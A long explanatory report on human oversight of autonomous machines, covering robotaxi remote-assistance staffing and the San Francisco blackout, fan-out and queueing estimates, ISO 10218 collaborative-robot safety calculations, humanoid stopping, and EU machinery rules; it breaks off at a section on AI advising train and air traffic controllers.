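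But collision avoidance has limits, particularly with children near schools. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a student ran into the road from between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child can appear too late for anyone to brake. If a remote assistant wrongly tells a car that it may pass a stopped school bus, the car can rely only on braking to avoid hitting a child.

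The critics are therefore right about the agent's answer, even if Waymo is right about who drives. A company that lets a person's answer release a stopped car should test those answers as thoroughly as its bus-recognition software, using difficult images and time pressure, and publish the error rate. Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants may be an important backup, and has asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use them. He also plans a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for the assistants' location, connection delay and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Limits on location and delay would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still. Reporting requirements would do more, if they cover how often a person's answer changes what a vehicle does and how often that answer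 is wrong.

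## One person responsible for many machines

A correct answer from a remote assistant is of little use if it arrives half an hour late. How long a vehicle waits depends on how many others need help at once and how many assistants are available. Companies have a strong reason to employ few assistants, since a driverless truck with its own full-time assistant would save no labour.

### The fan-out estimate

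Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

Suppose a yard truck runs by itself for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. Each truck takes up 2 minutes of the person's time in every 60, so 30 trucks would fill the hour:

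machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 58/2 + 1 = 30

The 1 stands for the truck that the person is helping while the other 29 drive.

The same formula covers very different machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood contrast a car, whose driver steers almost constantly and so can't drive a second one, with a factory robot that runs for days or months after a day of setup. Fan-out is a poor target, though, because a yard could raise it just by driving its trucks more slowly. Each truck would take longer to reach the next obstacle, but the yard would move fewer trailers.

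The answer of 30 is an upper limit because it assumes that the person never pauses and that each truck requests help exactly when the person has finished with the previous one. If driving times and help times instead vary randomly, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of almost 8 minutes for help that averages 2 minutes. About four of the 30 trucks would be stopped at any moment, instead of one.

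Switching between scenes also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, relearning its situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and relearning takes longer when their situations vary more. If switching added one minute to each request in the yard, the fan-out would drop from 30 to about 20.

Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated neglect time by measuring how long a robot could run when left alone. In practice, people stepped in early because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to get out of it. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the estimate leaves out false alarms, which take up the operator's time without helping any robot.

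### Ratios from other fleets

Measured ratios of machines to people from working warehouses, ports and drone delivery services are hard to find. Most published ratios come from experiments, simulations or calculations, and they vary greatly with what the person has to do.

Remote driving allows the fewest vehicles per person. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found almost no delay with 0.6 remote drivers per vehicle, or one person for about 1.7 vehicles. One driver can cover more than one vehicle by switching between them in the gaps between trips. Below 0.6 drivers per vehicle, performance fell steeply. At 0.5, the simulated fleet still completed more than 90% of its tours, but delays rose to between 5% and 10%.

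For inspection drones that mostly fly themselves, *FleetScape* (2026) estimated a fan-out of about 10 drones per operator. Pilot tests suggested that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, to take off after charging, follow a better route, or deal with a collision warning or lost GPS signal. The researchers made this estimate before their main study and used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

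For robots learning to handle objects, the time people spend on interventions can be a poor guide to how many staff are needed. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed the human interventions that a single robot needed and calculated that ten such robots would keep one operator busy for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. On these averages alone, one person could manage between 30 and more than 100 robots, but the paper warns that averages don't limit how many robots need help at once or how long they wait. In the different training system described in *HELP* (2026), two people typically supervise twelve robots. One takes over robots remotely, while the other walks the floor, resets the robots and flags any that are going wrong. The two systems differ too much for a strict comparison, but a count of interventions leaves out work such as resets and floor checks.

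That extra work can cancel the benefit of the machines. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that need people to load them, receive their deliveries, clean them and sometimes rescue them. This support took about 29 minutes a day with one robot and 96 to 100 minutes with four, adjusted for hospital size. Every robot fleet in the comparison delivered late more often than human porters alone. With two robots, the share of urgent deliveries that were late or incomplete rose by 0.82 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 3.9%. Waiting for human support, rather than flat batteries, caused the increase.

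People can handle a little overlap between requests. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators guiding automated vehicles past roadworks, participants were more satisfied with two requests at a time than with one. However, they were alert and rested, and an operator at the end of a night shift may not be.

### How a queue gets out of hand

Large fleets usually share their assistants, so workload is best measured across the whole pool. If 1,000 vehicles share 40 assistants, and each vehicle sends one request an hour that takes 2 minutes to handle, the fleet creates 2,000 minutes of work an hour. The assistants have 40 × 60 = 2,400 minutes available, so they are busy 83% of the time.

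When the assistants share the vehicles and requests arrive at random, about one vehicle in five has to wait, and the average wait is less than 4 seconds. If each assistant instead had a separate group of 25 vehicles, the average wait would be more than 4 minutes, because some assistants would have several vehicles waiting while others had nothing to do.

Now suppose that something changes on the roads and each vehicle needs help after every 20 minutes of driving.

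1. Each assistant finishes a request every 2 minutes, so 40 assistants can finish 20 a minute.
2. If nobody had to wait, each vehicle would drive for 20 minutes and get help for 2. A thousand vehicles would then send 1,000/22, or about 45, requests a minute. That is more than twice what the staff can answer, so a queue forms.
3. A waiting vehicle sends no new requests, which eventually stops the queue from growing. It settles when the fleet sends exactly 20 requests a minute.
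4. For 1,000 vehicles to send 20 requests a minute, each must send one every 1,000/20 = 50 minutes.
5. Each vehicle spends 20 of those 50 minutes driving. The other 30 are the response time, made up of 28 minutes of waiting and 2 of help.
6. At any moment, 30/50 of the fleet, or 600 vehicles, is standing still. Assistants are helping 40 of them and the other 560 are waiting.

The table shows how abruptly the delay grows.

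| Driving time between requests | Mean response time, including help | Vehicles standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 58 min | About 2 min | About 34 |
| 40 min | 10 min | 200 |
| 20 min | 30 min | 600 |
| 10 min | 40 min | 800 |

The staff can keep up as long as vehicles drive for at least 48 minutes between requests. Below that, each minute less of driving adds a minute to the response time. On quiet days, the staff are busy 83% of the time and vehicles hardly wait, so a manager who saw only those days would have little warning of these delays.

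Real streets are probably worse than this model, because a vehicle waiting in a traffic lane can block others, which may then request help too.

An average request rate also doesn't account for correlated demand, in which many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that if automated vehicles did all the driving in the United States and made one five-minute request per 397 hours of operation, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. A large emergency could produce 147,000 requests at once, nearly eight for each operator even if all of them were working. Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, develops a staffing method for requests that arrive in large batches. It calculates the probability that demand will exceed the staff's capacity, which is a better basis for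 planning than average demand.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they also sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm before proceeding, a precaution from the company's early deployment.

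Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Demand was correlated because the cars' uncertainty had a single cause and each car sent its own confirmation request. The same precaution had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo, presumably because the agents could still keep up.

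City supervisors questioned Waymo about the night at a hearing on March 2, 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts of the hearing describe more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. A count of stoppages, which can include the same car several times, seems more plausible because Waymo's whole fleet in five metropolitan areas had just over 2,500 vehicles at the time (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*).

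SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told state regulators in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That may well be accurate, but even one 40-minute ambulance delay could seriously harm a patient.

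Waymo's telephone line for first responders also failed under the load. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two more.

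CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the stalled cars to the loss of 5G service, which cut the cars off from their base. Waymo's account fits the evidence better, since a backlog of requests can build up only if the cars can send them. But both problems could have contributed, because a poor connection makes each exchange take longer. In the example above, doubling the help time from 2 minutes to 4 would halve the number of requests the staff can answer.

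Soon after the outage, Smith speculated about two more possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and reassigning requests, which could cause far longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo has not released the data that would show what happened, and at the hearing its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

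Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The cars did behave as Waymo had designed them to, but the rule for when a car asks for help is part of its software, and Waymo's main correction was to that rule. According to Wang, the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an agent. Waymo also said it had trained its hotline staff further, introduced a form of triage and improved its staffing for major incidents, though it would not say how many people it had added.

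The city continued to complain after these changes. Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

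### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as "overseeing" the fleet, which makes this ratio sound like a workload.

Waymo's 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents give a ratio of about 43 to 1, but this doesn't show how busy each agent is. The 3,000 vehicles include those that are parked, charging or under repair, and Waymo has not said how many are driving at any given time. The 70 agents include the team that handles collisions and talks to the police, and some requests to the other agents only concern whether a car is clean or empty. Most importantly, the ratio leaves out how often the cars request help and how long each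 answer takes. In the example of 1,000 vehicles and 40 assistants, the ratio was 25 to 1 on both the day when vehicles waited a few seconds for help and the day when they waited 28 minutes.

Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help the average ride gets. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet gives more than 400,000 rides. That leaves at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including any time the agents spend waiting for a request. The cars therefore do nearly all their driving without human help, as Waymo says. But the February figures don't show how many agents were available on the night of the blackout, or how many requests they received.

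### Keeping the queue short

Reducing the number of requests helps most, because it benefits every vehicle at once and requires no extra staff. Waymo's message about regional outages reduces requests about dark signals, but a car then goes without a human check it might have needed. This seems worthwhile at a dark signal, since the four-way stop is a simple rule and the car can detect crossing traffic itself. It would be less worthwhile for a stopped school bus. The next surge in requests could also have a different cause, such as smoke, flooding or a crowd, and a message about power failures would not reduce it.

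One answer can also serve a group of cars. If five cars on average could use each answer about a blocked or dark junction, the surge in the example would fall from 45 requests a minute to 9, fewer than on a normal day. The software would have to verify reliably that the cars face the same situation, and a wrong answer would reach every car in the group.

Triage determines which machines get help first, though it does not shorten the queue. A car blocking a fire engine should come before one that has stopped in a parking bay. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking others. Agents may therefore also need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. Some problems are better handled by someone on site. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) reports an experiment with a nursing robot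 in which assigning each failure to a remote or local operator, depending on the circumstances, significantly reduced task completion time.

A car may not recognise the fire engine behind it, so a phone call from the firefighters is often the best way to learn which car needs attention first. This is why the hotline's failure was so damaging. The hotline needs its own staff, who stay on it even when requests from cars pile up. Since July 2026, California law has required that first responders be able to reach a person within 30 seconds.

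To answer 45 requests a minute without a growing queue, the hypothetical fleet would need at least 91 assistants instead of 40. The extra staff would have to be nearby, because about 250 vehicles would be standing still within the first 10 minutes of the surge, and people who had to travel to the office would arrive too late. Agents who normally do other work in the same building could help if they hold the right certificates. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

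The last option is to limit the number of vehicles on the road to what the staff could handle on a bad day. With 40 assistants and a request after every 20 minutes of driving, the limit is 20 × 22 = 440 vehicles, less than half of the imaginary fleet. Few companies would accept such a limit all year round, but they can reduce the number of vehicles as demand for help rises. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are, and will reduce the availability of its robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre if necessary.

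Withdrawing vehicles works only if they can leave the road without help. An earthquake could cut the network connection as well as the power, and then no number of remote assistants would be enough. Koopman argues that, after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake properly. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for assistance, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3 instead of Level 4. A useful permit test would cut off all remote assistance to a simulated fleet during rush hour and count the cars still blocking a lane ten minutes later.

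## People and robots in the same workspace

A factory worker who reaches across a robot arm, or a picker who steps into an aisle used by driverless trucks, often has no way to control the machine and may have less than a second to get clear. The machine has to stop in time or hit gently enough to cause no injury. For decades, factories avoided the problem by putting robots behind fences. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, explain that it is usually much easier to show that a fence keeps people out than that the robot behind it is safe. A factory that removes the fence has to replace it with sensors and software, which Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent risks to workplace safety*, call a "soft cage".

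### Collaboration under ISO 10218

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the program. New editions of both appeared in February 2025.

The rules for people working beside robots used to be in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) says that part 2 now incorporates most of them. ISO's web page for part 2 (2025) still lists the older document as a complement, though, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the document will eventually become its own standard.

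The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. This makes sense, since an arm that is harmless when it moves foam blocks can be deadly when it holds a blade. People and robots can share a workspace in four main ways:

- *Protective stop*: the robot stops automatically when a person enters a monitored area, for example by breaking a light curtain. It can then remain powered in a monitored standstill, in which a safety function checks that it does not move.
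- *Hand-guided control*: a person leads the robot by hand, typically while holding a switch that stops it when released.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch.
- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch a person, but the design keeps the force and pressure below set limits.

The 2011 edition listed a monitored stop as a fourth method of collaboration. The 2025 edition keeps the other three as collaborative methods and treats stopping and standstill as general safety functions. One installation can combine several methods. A robot might carry a car door at full speed while nobody is near, slow down as a worker approaches, and then let the worker guide the door into place.

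Each safety function must also reach a required level of reliability, called a performance level, which runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is level d for a protective stop but only c for an emergency stop, because an emergency stop only supplements the other protection and works only if somebody presses the button. Part 1 also creates a class of very weak robots that generally need only level b.

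### Keeping a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a minimum distance between the person and the robot:

distance = human travel + robot travel while reacting + robot stopping distance + intrusion allowance + position uncertainty

Human travel is the distance a person moves before the robot stands still, including during the robot's reaction time. The intrusion allowance is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Position uncertainty covers errors in locating both the person and the robot.

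Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves toward the person at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The second column adds 0.2 seconds of delay, perhaps because a camera system takes longer to recognise the person.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
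| Robot travel while reacting | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot stopping distance | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainty allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 0.97 m | 1.39 m |

About two-thirds of the shorter distance comes from the person's own walking, so slowing the robot has a limited effect unless it also stops sooner. An extra fifth of a second of delay doubles the circle around a single hazardous point from about 3 to 6 square metres, and people have to stay out of that area while the robot works at that speed.

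The required distance also depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes people move. A related standard, ISO 13855, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead assumed 0.8 m/s, citing the size of the workspace. A hand speed of 2.0 m/s would have added 28 centimetres to the required distance, given that experiment's reaction time of 0.08 seconds and stopping time of 0.15 seconds.

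The robot doesn't have to stop as soon as someone comes closer than 0.97 metres. A slower robot needs less time and space to stop, so it can keep working at a reduced speed. If it brakes at a constant rate a, solving the distance formula for the robot's speed gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, T the reaction time, S the current distance and C the combined allowances. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) plans robot paths with a speed limit based on these quantities. In the example with the shorter reaction time, the robot brakes at about 1.67 m/s², which gives these limits:

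| Distance to the person | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|
| 0.97 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

Many installations use simpler rules. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to a person's distance when they are in the warning field, and stops if they enter the protective field. The method also uses cameras to map where workers stand over time, then proposes better boundaries and compares their cost, cycle time and use of space. This is a sensible use of cameras, because the scanner still triggers the stop and engineers can check the proposed boundaries before using them.

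More advanced controllers predict the distance instead of reacting to its current value. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calculates how close the person and robot would get while the robot brakes. It assumes that the person's acceleration toward or away from the robot stays constant during braking, and relies on the allowance C to cover any error. The constant-acceleration assumption is reasonable for someone walking past, but less so for someone who trips.

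Unexpected robot motion can also startle people into moving involuntarily, as it did in experiments described in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023). Participants quickly got used to the robot, and age, gender and profession had no significant effect. New workers may therefore need slower robots at first. The experiments don't show whether people who have worked beside a robot for a year become careless, as people do when they monitor reliable automation.

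Liu and Tomizuka (2018) note in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* that a person can always find a way to collide with a robot arm on a fixed base, especially on purpose, so even a perfect controller can't guarantee that nobody will touch it. They recommend adding their collision-avoiding planner to a robot that is already safe to touch, instead of relying on the planner alone.

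### How fast a robot may hit someone

Power and force limiting accepts that contact will happen. The permitted speed follows from an energy balance:

1. Treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k, in newtons per metre. Compressing it until the force reaches the limit F stores an energy of F²/(2k).
2. Let m_R be the robot's effective mass at the point of contact and m_H the effective mass of the body part. If they meet at relative speed v, the energy available to compress the spring is μv²/2, where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass of the pair.
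3. At the highest permitted speed, these energies are equal: μv²/2 = F²/(2k).

Solving for the speed gives

v = F / √(μk)

A heavier robot or a stiffer body part lowers the speed limit, and a higher force limit raises it. The effective mass of a robot arm depends on its posture and load, so the safe speed can change during a single movement.

ISO 10218 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that can move away. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part, for example against a workbench. The next table is based on assumed values and a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg.

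| Contact | F | k | m_H | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 140 N | 75,000 N/m | Cannot move | 0.16 m/s |

The hand is stiffer than the chest, but the robot is allowed to hit a free hand faster because the hand is light and moves away. If the robot pins the hand against the table, the reduced mass μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg and the permitted force is lower, so the speed limit drops by almost 90%. Even this lower speed may be too fast, because the formula includes only kinetic energy. A motor that keeps pushing after contact adds more energy, so the robot must also detect the contact and stop or back away.

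The pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. If the pressure limit is 200 newtons per square centimetre and a sharp corner touches only half a square centimetre of skin, the force has to stay below 100 newtons. The speed limit for the free hand then falls from 1.36 to 0.49 m/s. Rounding or padding the corner may therefore make the work faster as well as safer.

### Where the body limits come from

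The limits come partly from experiments on pain and partly from research on injury. For ISO/TS 15066, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body and recorded when the pressure became painful. Research on injury mostly uses cadavers and other substitutes because injuring volunteers seriously would be unethical. Hamad and colleagues point out that most of the cadavers in published impact experiments came from older adults, which makes estimates of the risk to younger people very uncertain.

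Basing limits on pain instead of injury leaves a safety margin for most workers. But 100 healthy volunteers can't represent all factory workers, and an average worker's limit may be wrong for someone with fragile bones. Eder and colleagues suggested that a robot might need to be calibrated to the person who works with it, which would be difficult on a production line where workers change places every hour.

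The 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions in an informative annex, so they are not binding. But Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the standard now requires whoever builds the installation to measure contact forces and pressures. This is an improvement because a calculation can easily miss a protruding screw or a cable that stiffens the arm. The instructions must also state details such as the contact areas and effective masses for power and force limiting, and the stopping distances and number of people for separation monitoring.

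### Mobile robots, zones and tags

ISO 10218 does not cover how a wheeled robot moves around. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which also applies to many mobile warehouse robots. A robot arm on a driverless truck therefore falls under both standards. The builder has to consider hazards that neither part has alone, such as the arm swinging beyond the area the truck's scanner monitors.

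ISO 3691-4 divides the floor into zones according to who may enter and how well the truck can protect them. In an ordinary operating zone, people and trucks mix, and the truck has to detect a person in its path and stop. Where a truck passes close enough to a rack or wall to crush someone, the site needs extra measures such as lower speed and warnings. In restricted or confined zones, the site limits access to authorised people or uses barriers, often because the trucks there can't protect people by themselves.

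Sensors can't detect a person behind a rack. Suppose a picker steps out half a metre in front of a truck that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². Even if the picker immediately stands still, the truck can stop in time only if it was travelling at about 0.8 m/s or less. A warehouse can slow its trucks at every aisle end, but it may be cheaper to move the racks back or route people elsewhere.

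Some sites create human-only zones that trucks are not allowed to enter. If the boundary exists only in the trucks' map, it fails when a truck miscalculates its position, but a kerb or gate still works.

Wearable tags signal people's locations to the trucks. Amazon has given workers who enter its robot areas a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down. A tag can reveal someone behind a rack, where a laser scanner can't detect them. But a truck that relies on tags will not detect a visitor without one or a worker whose tag has a flat battery. Jansen and colleagues follow the Dutch order of priority for workplace safety, which is to remove the hazard first, then use measures that protect a whole group, then individual measures, and finally personal protective equipment. A tag belongs near the end of that order because it protects only the person who wears it. It is a useful addition to the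 scanner, and a gate that opens only for a working tag would reduce the risk that someone enters without one.

### Humanoids that fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power normally makes a fixed arm or a wheeled truck safe, because the arm's brakes lock or the truck comes to rest. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, it needs power and working software to keep its balance. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap.

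A Siemens team had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up and put down small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill.

Detection, processing and transmission normally took about a tenth of a second at most. The robot then needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, depending partly on where it was in its stride. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down before it can stop. Stopping too abruptly can also make it fall.

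Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total time at about 1.1 seconds. They seem to assume a normal radio delay, because their figures add up to about 1.27 seconds if the connection uses the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the system declares it lost. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer. Both distances are more than the width of the whole workspace, even without counting the robot's own steps toward the person.

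The robot also stayed upright in all 12 trials in which the team interrupted communication, and came to a standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is promising, but 12 trials without a fall are statistically compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22%. Engineers can assess the light curtain and the safety controller with established methods, but they have no equivalent figures for the balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Until they have such figures, a factory should keep people far enough away that a falling humanoid can't reach them.

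### When learned perception has to find the person

A safety laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters its protective field, whether a person or a cardboard box. A camera with a neural network can tell the two apart, which avoids unnecessary stops. But if the robot stops only for objects that the network recognises as people, it will not stop for a person the network fails to recognise.

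Performance level d, the default for a protective stop, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 100 robots more than three years of running nonstop, and a new version of the neural network could make much of the evidence obsolete. For a relay or a laser scanner, engineers instead combine failure data on the components with known circuit designs and automatic self-checks. That method is not enough for a neural network, which can give a wrong answer even when every component works.

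Redundancy also helps less, because a network's errors are not independent, just as two remote agents looking at the same unclear picture do not make independent errors. If a network fails to recognize a worker crouching under a dark coat, it will probably fail again on the next image, and a second network trained on the same pictures may well fail too.

Robots that learn new tasks at work are also hard to assess for safety. Eder and colleagues explain that conventional safety assessment requires the system and task to be complete before use. A task taught by demonstration doesn't exist until a worker demonstrates it. Checking the worker's movements is not enough, because a robot with a different hand and grip may reach the same goal by moving differently. Learning by trial and error is worse, since the robot has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad.

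Their proposed remedy is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each action against fixed safety rules and blocks those that break them. It doesn't need to predict everything the robot might learn, because it only has to check the robot's next action. This works well for rules about speed, force or position, but a rule such as "keep away from people" brings back the original problem, because the monitor has to detect where the people are.

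In the most convincing current design, learned perception can make a robot more cautious but never less cautious. A network that recognises a worker 5 metres away can slow the robot early, while a conventional scanner still triggers the stop. If the network fails, the work becomes less efficient but the worker keeps the same protection. Ding and colleagues followed a similar principle. They gave their humanoid a laser-based obstacle stop but left it out of the safety calculation because nobody had established its reliability. But the robot still stops for cardboard boxes, so the factory loses much of the camera's intended benefit.

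The BAMKI project, led by the Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is working on methods that might eventually justify more trust in learned components. DLR's *Designing safe AI robotics for people, mobility and logistics* describes AI-based service robots for logistics and an existing method for designing safe AI components, which the project is extending to protect them against attacks. The project is also developing HAICoSAFE, a framework for designing and evaluating cooperation between people, AI and robots. It plans demonstrations that include logistics with the modular vehicle U-Shift and AI systems for ship maintenance. DLR's description gives no test results, so it is too early to judge whether the framework makes such cooperation safer.

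### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 20, 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive and becomes the first EU machinery law with specific rules for machine learning in safety functions. An independent body must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before the manufacturer can sell it. The same applies to such a system built into a machine. The wording leaves room for dispute about whether this covers a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before delivery, because its behaviour no longer evolves in use.

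Under other requirements, a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Manufacturers must consider psychological stress from working with the machine as well as injuries from contact with it. Autonomous mobile machinery needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine from a distance. Like the remote monitor in the freight yard, this function can only supplement automatic braking.

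The EU's AI Act overlaps with these rules. As adopted in 2024, it classifies an AI safety component as high-risk if the machine it belongs to requires independent assessment. The EU has since been revising the Act, so manufacturers need to check the current version for any duties beyond those in the Machinery Regulation.

IBF Solutions reports that the EU recognised the European versions of the ISO 10218:2025 robot standards on September 7, 2026. Manufacturers who follow them can therefore presume that they meet the legal requirements the standards cover. But this recognition applies under the old directive, which the new regulation replaces less than five months later.

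### How often people get hurt

Deaths involving robots are rare. Larry Layne searched US records of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017 and found 41, or about 1.6 a year, most of them involving stationary robots. More than 100,000 US workers died from injuries at work in the same period, so robots were involved in fewer than one death in 2,000. Working beside a robot could still be dangerous, since most workers in those years never came near one and many robots stood behind fences. Estimating the risk would require the number of hours people spent within reach of a robot, which these records do not contain.

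Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Rania Gihleb and colleagues compared US regions with different exposure to industrial robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers each year. The study covers all industrial robots, including those behind fences, so it can't show whether removing the fences is safe.

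Warehouses may have a different pattern of injuries. Gordon Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that those with robots had fewer severe injuries but more minor ones. A plausible reason is that robots bring shelves to workers, who walk less but repeat the same movements faster. Separation monitoring and force limits don't prevent strained shoulders, so an operator who counts only collisions could miss much of the harm.

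To compare the methods of sharing a workspace, researchers would need injury rates per million hours of shared work, recorded separately for fenced robots, separation monitoring, force limiting and mobile trucks. Factories could collect much of this data automatically, because their scanners already register when someone enters a monitored area. Factories should also record how often a robot makes a protective stop, since these stops are far more common than injuries and could reveal a badly placed aisle before anyone is hurt.

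## AI that advises human controllers

Train dispatchers and air traffic controllers direct machines from a distance. The decisions are formally theirs, and they usually have minutes to make them, whereas a factory worker beside a robot has a fraction of a second. AI can take over part of the decision-making by predicting conflicts, such as two trains needing the same track or two aircraft passing too close, and ranking possible solutions. The person then accepts, edits or rejects the top-ranked solution.

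Bad advice is more dangerous in air traffic control than in rail dispatching. On a modern railway, signalling equipment called an interlocking prevents conflicting routes from being set, even if the dispatcher approves them, so a poor recommendation usually causes delays rather than deaths. When an air traffic controller approves a bad instruction, fewer safeguards remain, mainly the pilots' judgment and the collision alerts on the ground and in the cockpit.

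### Two late trains and one platform

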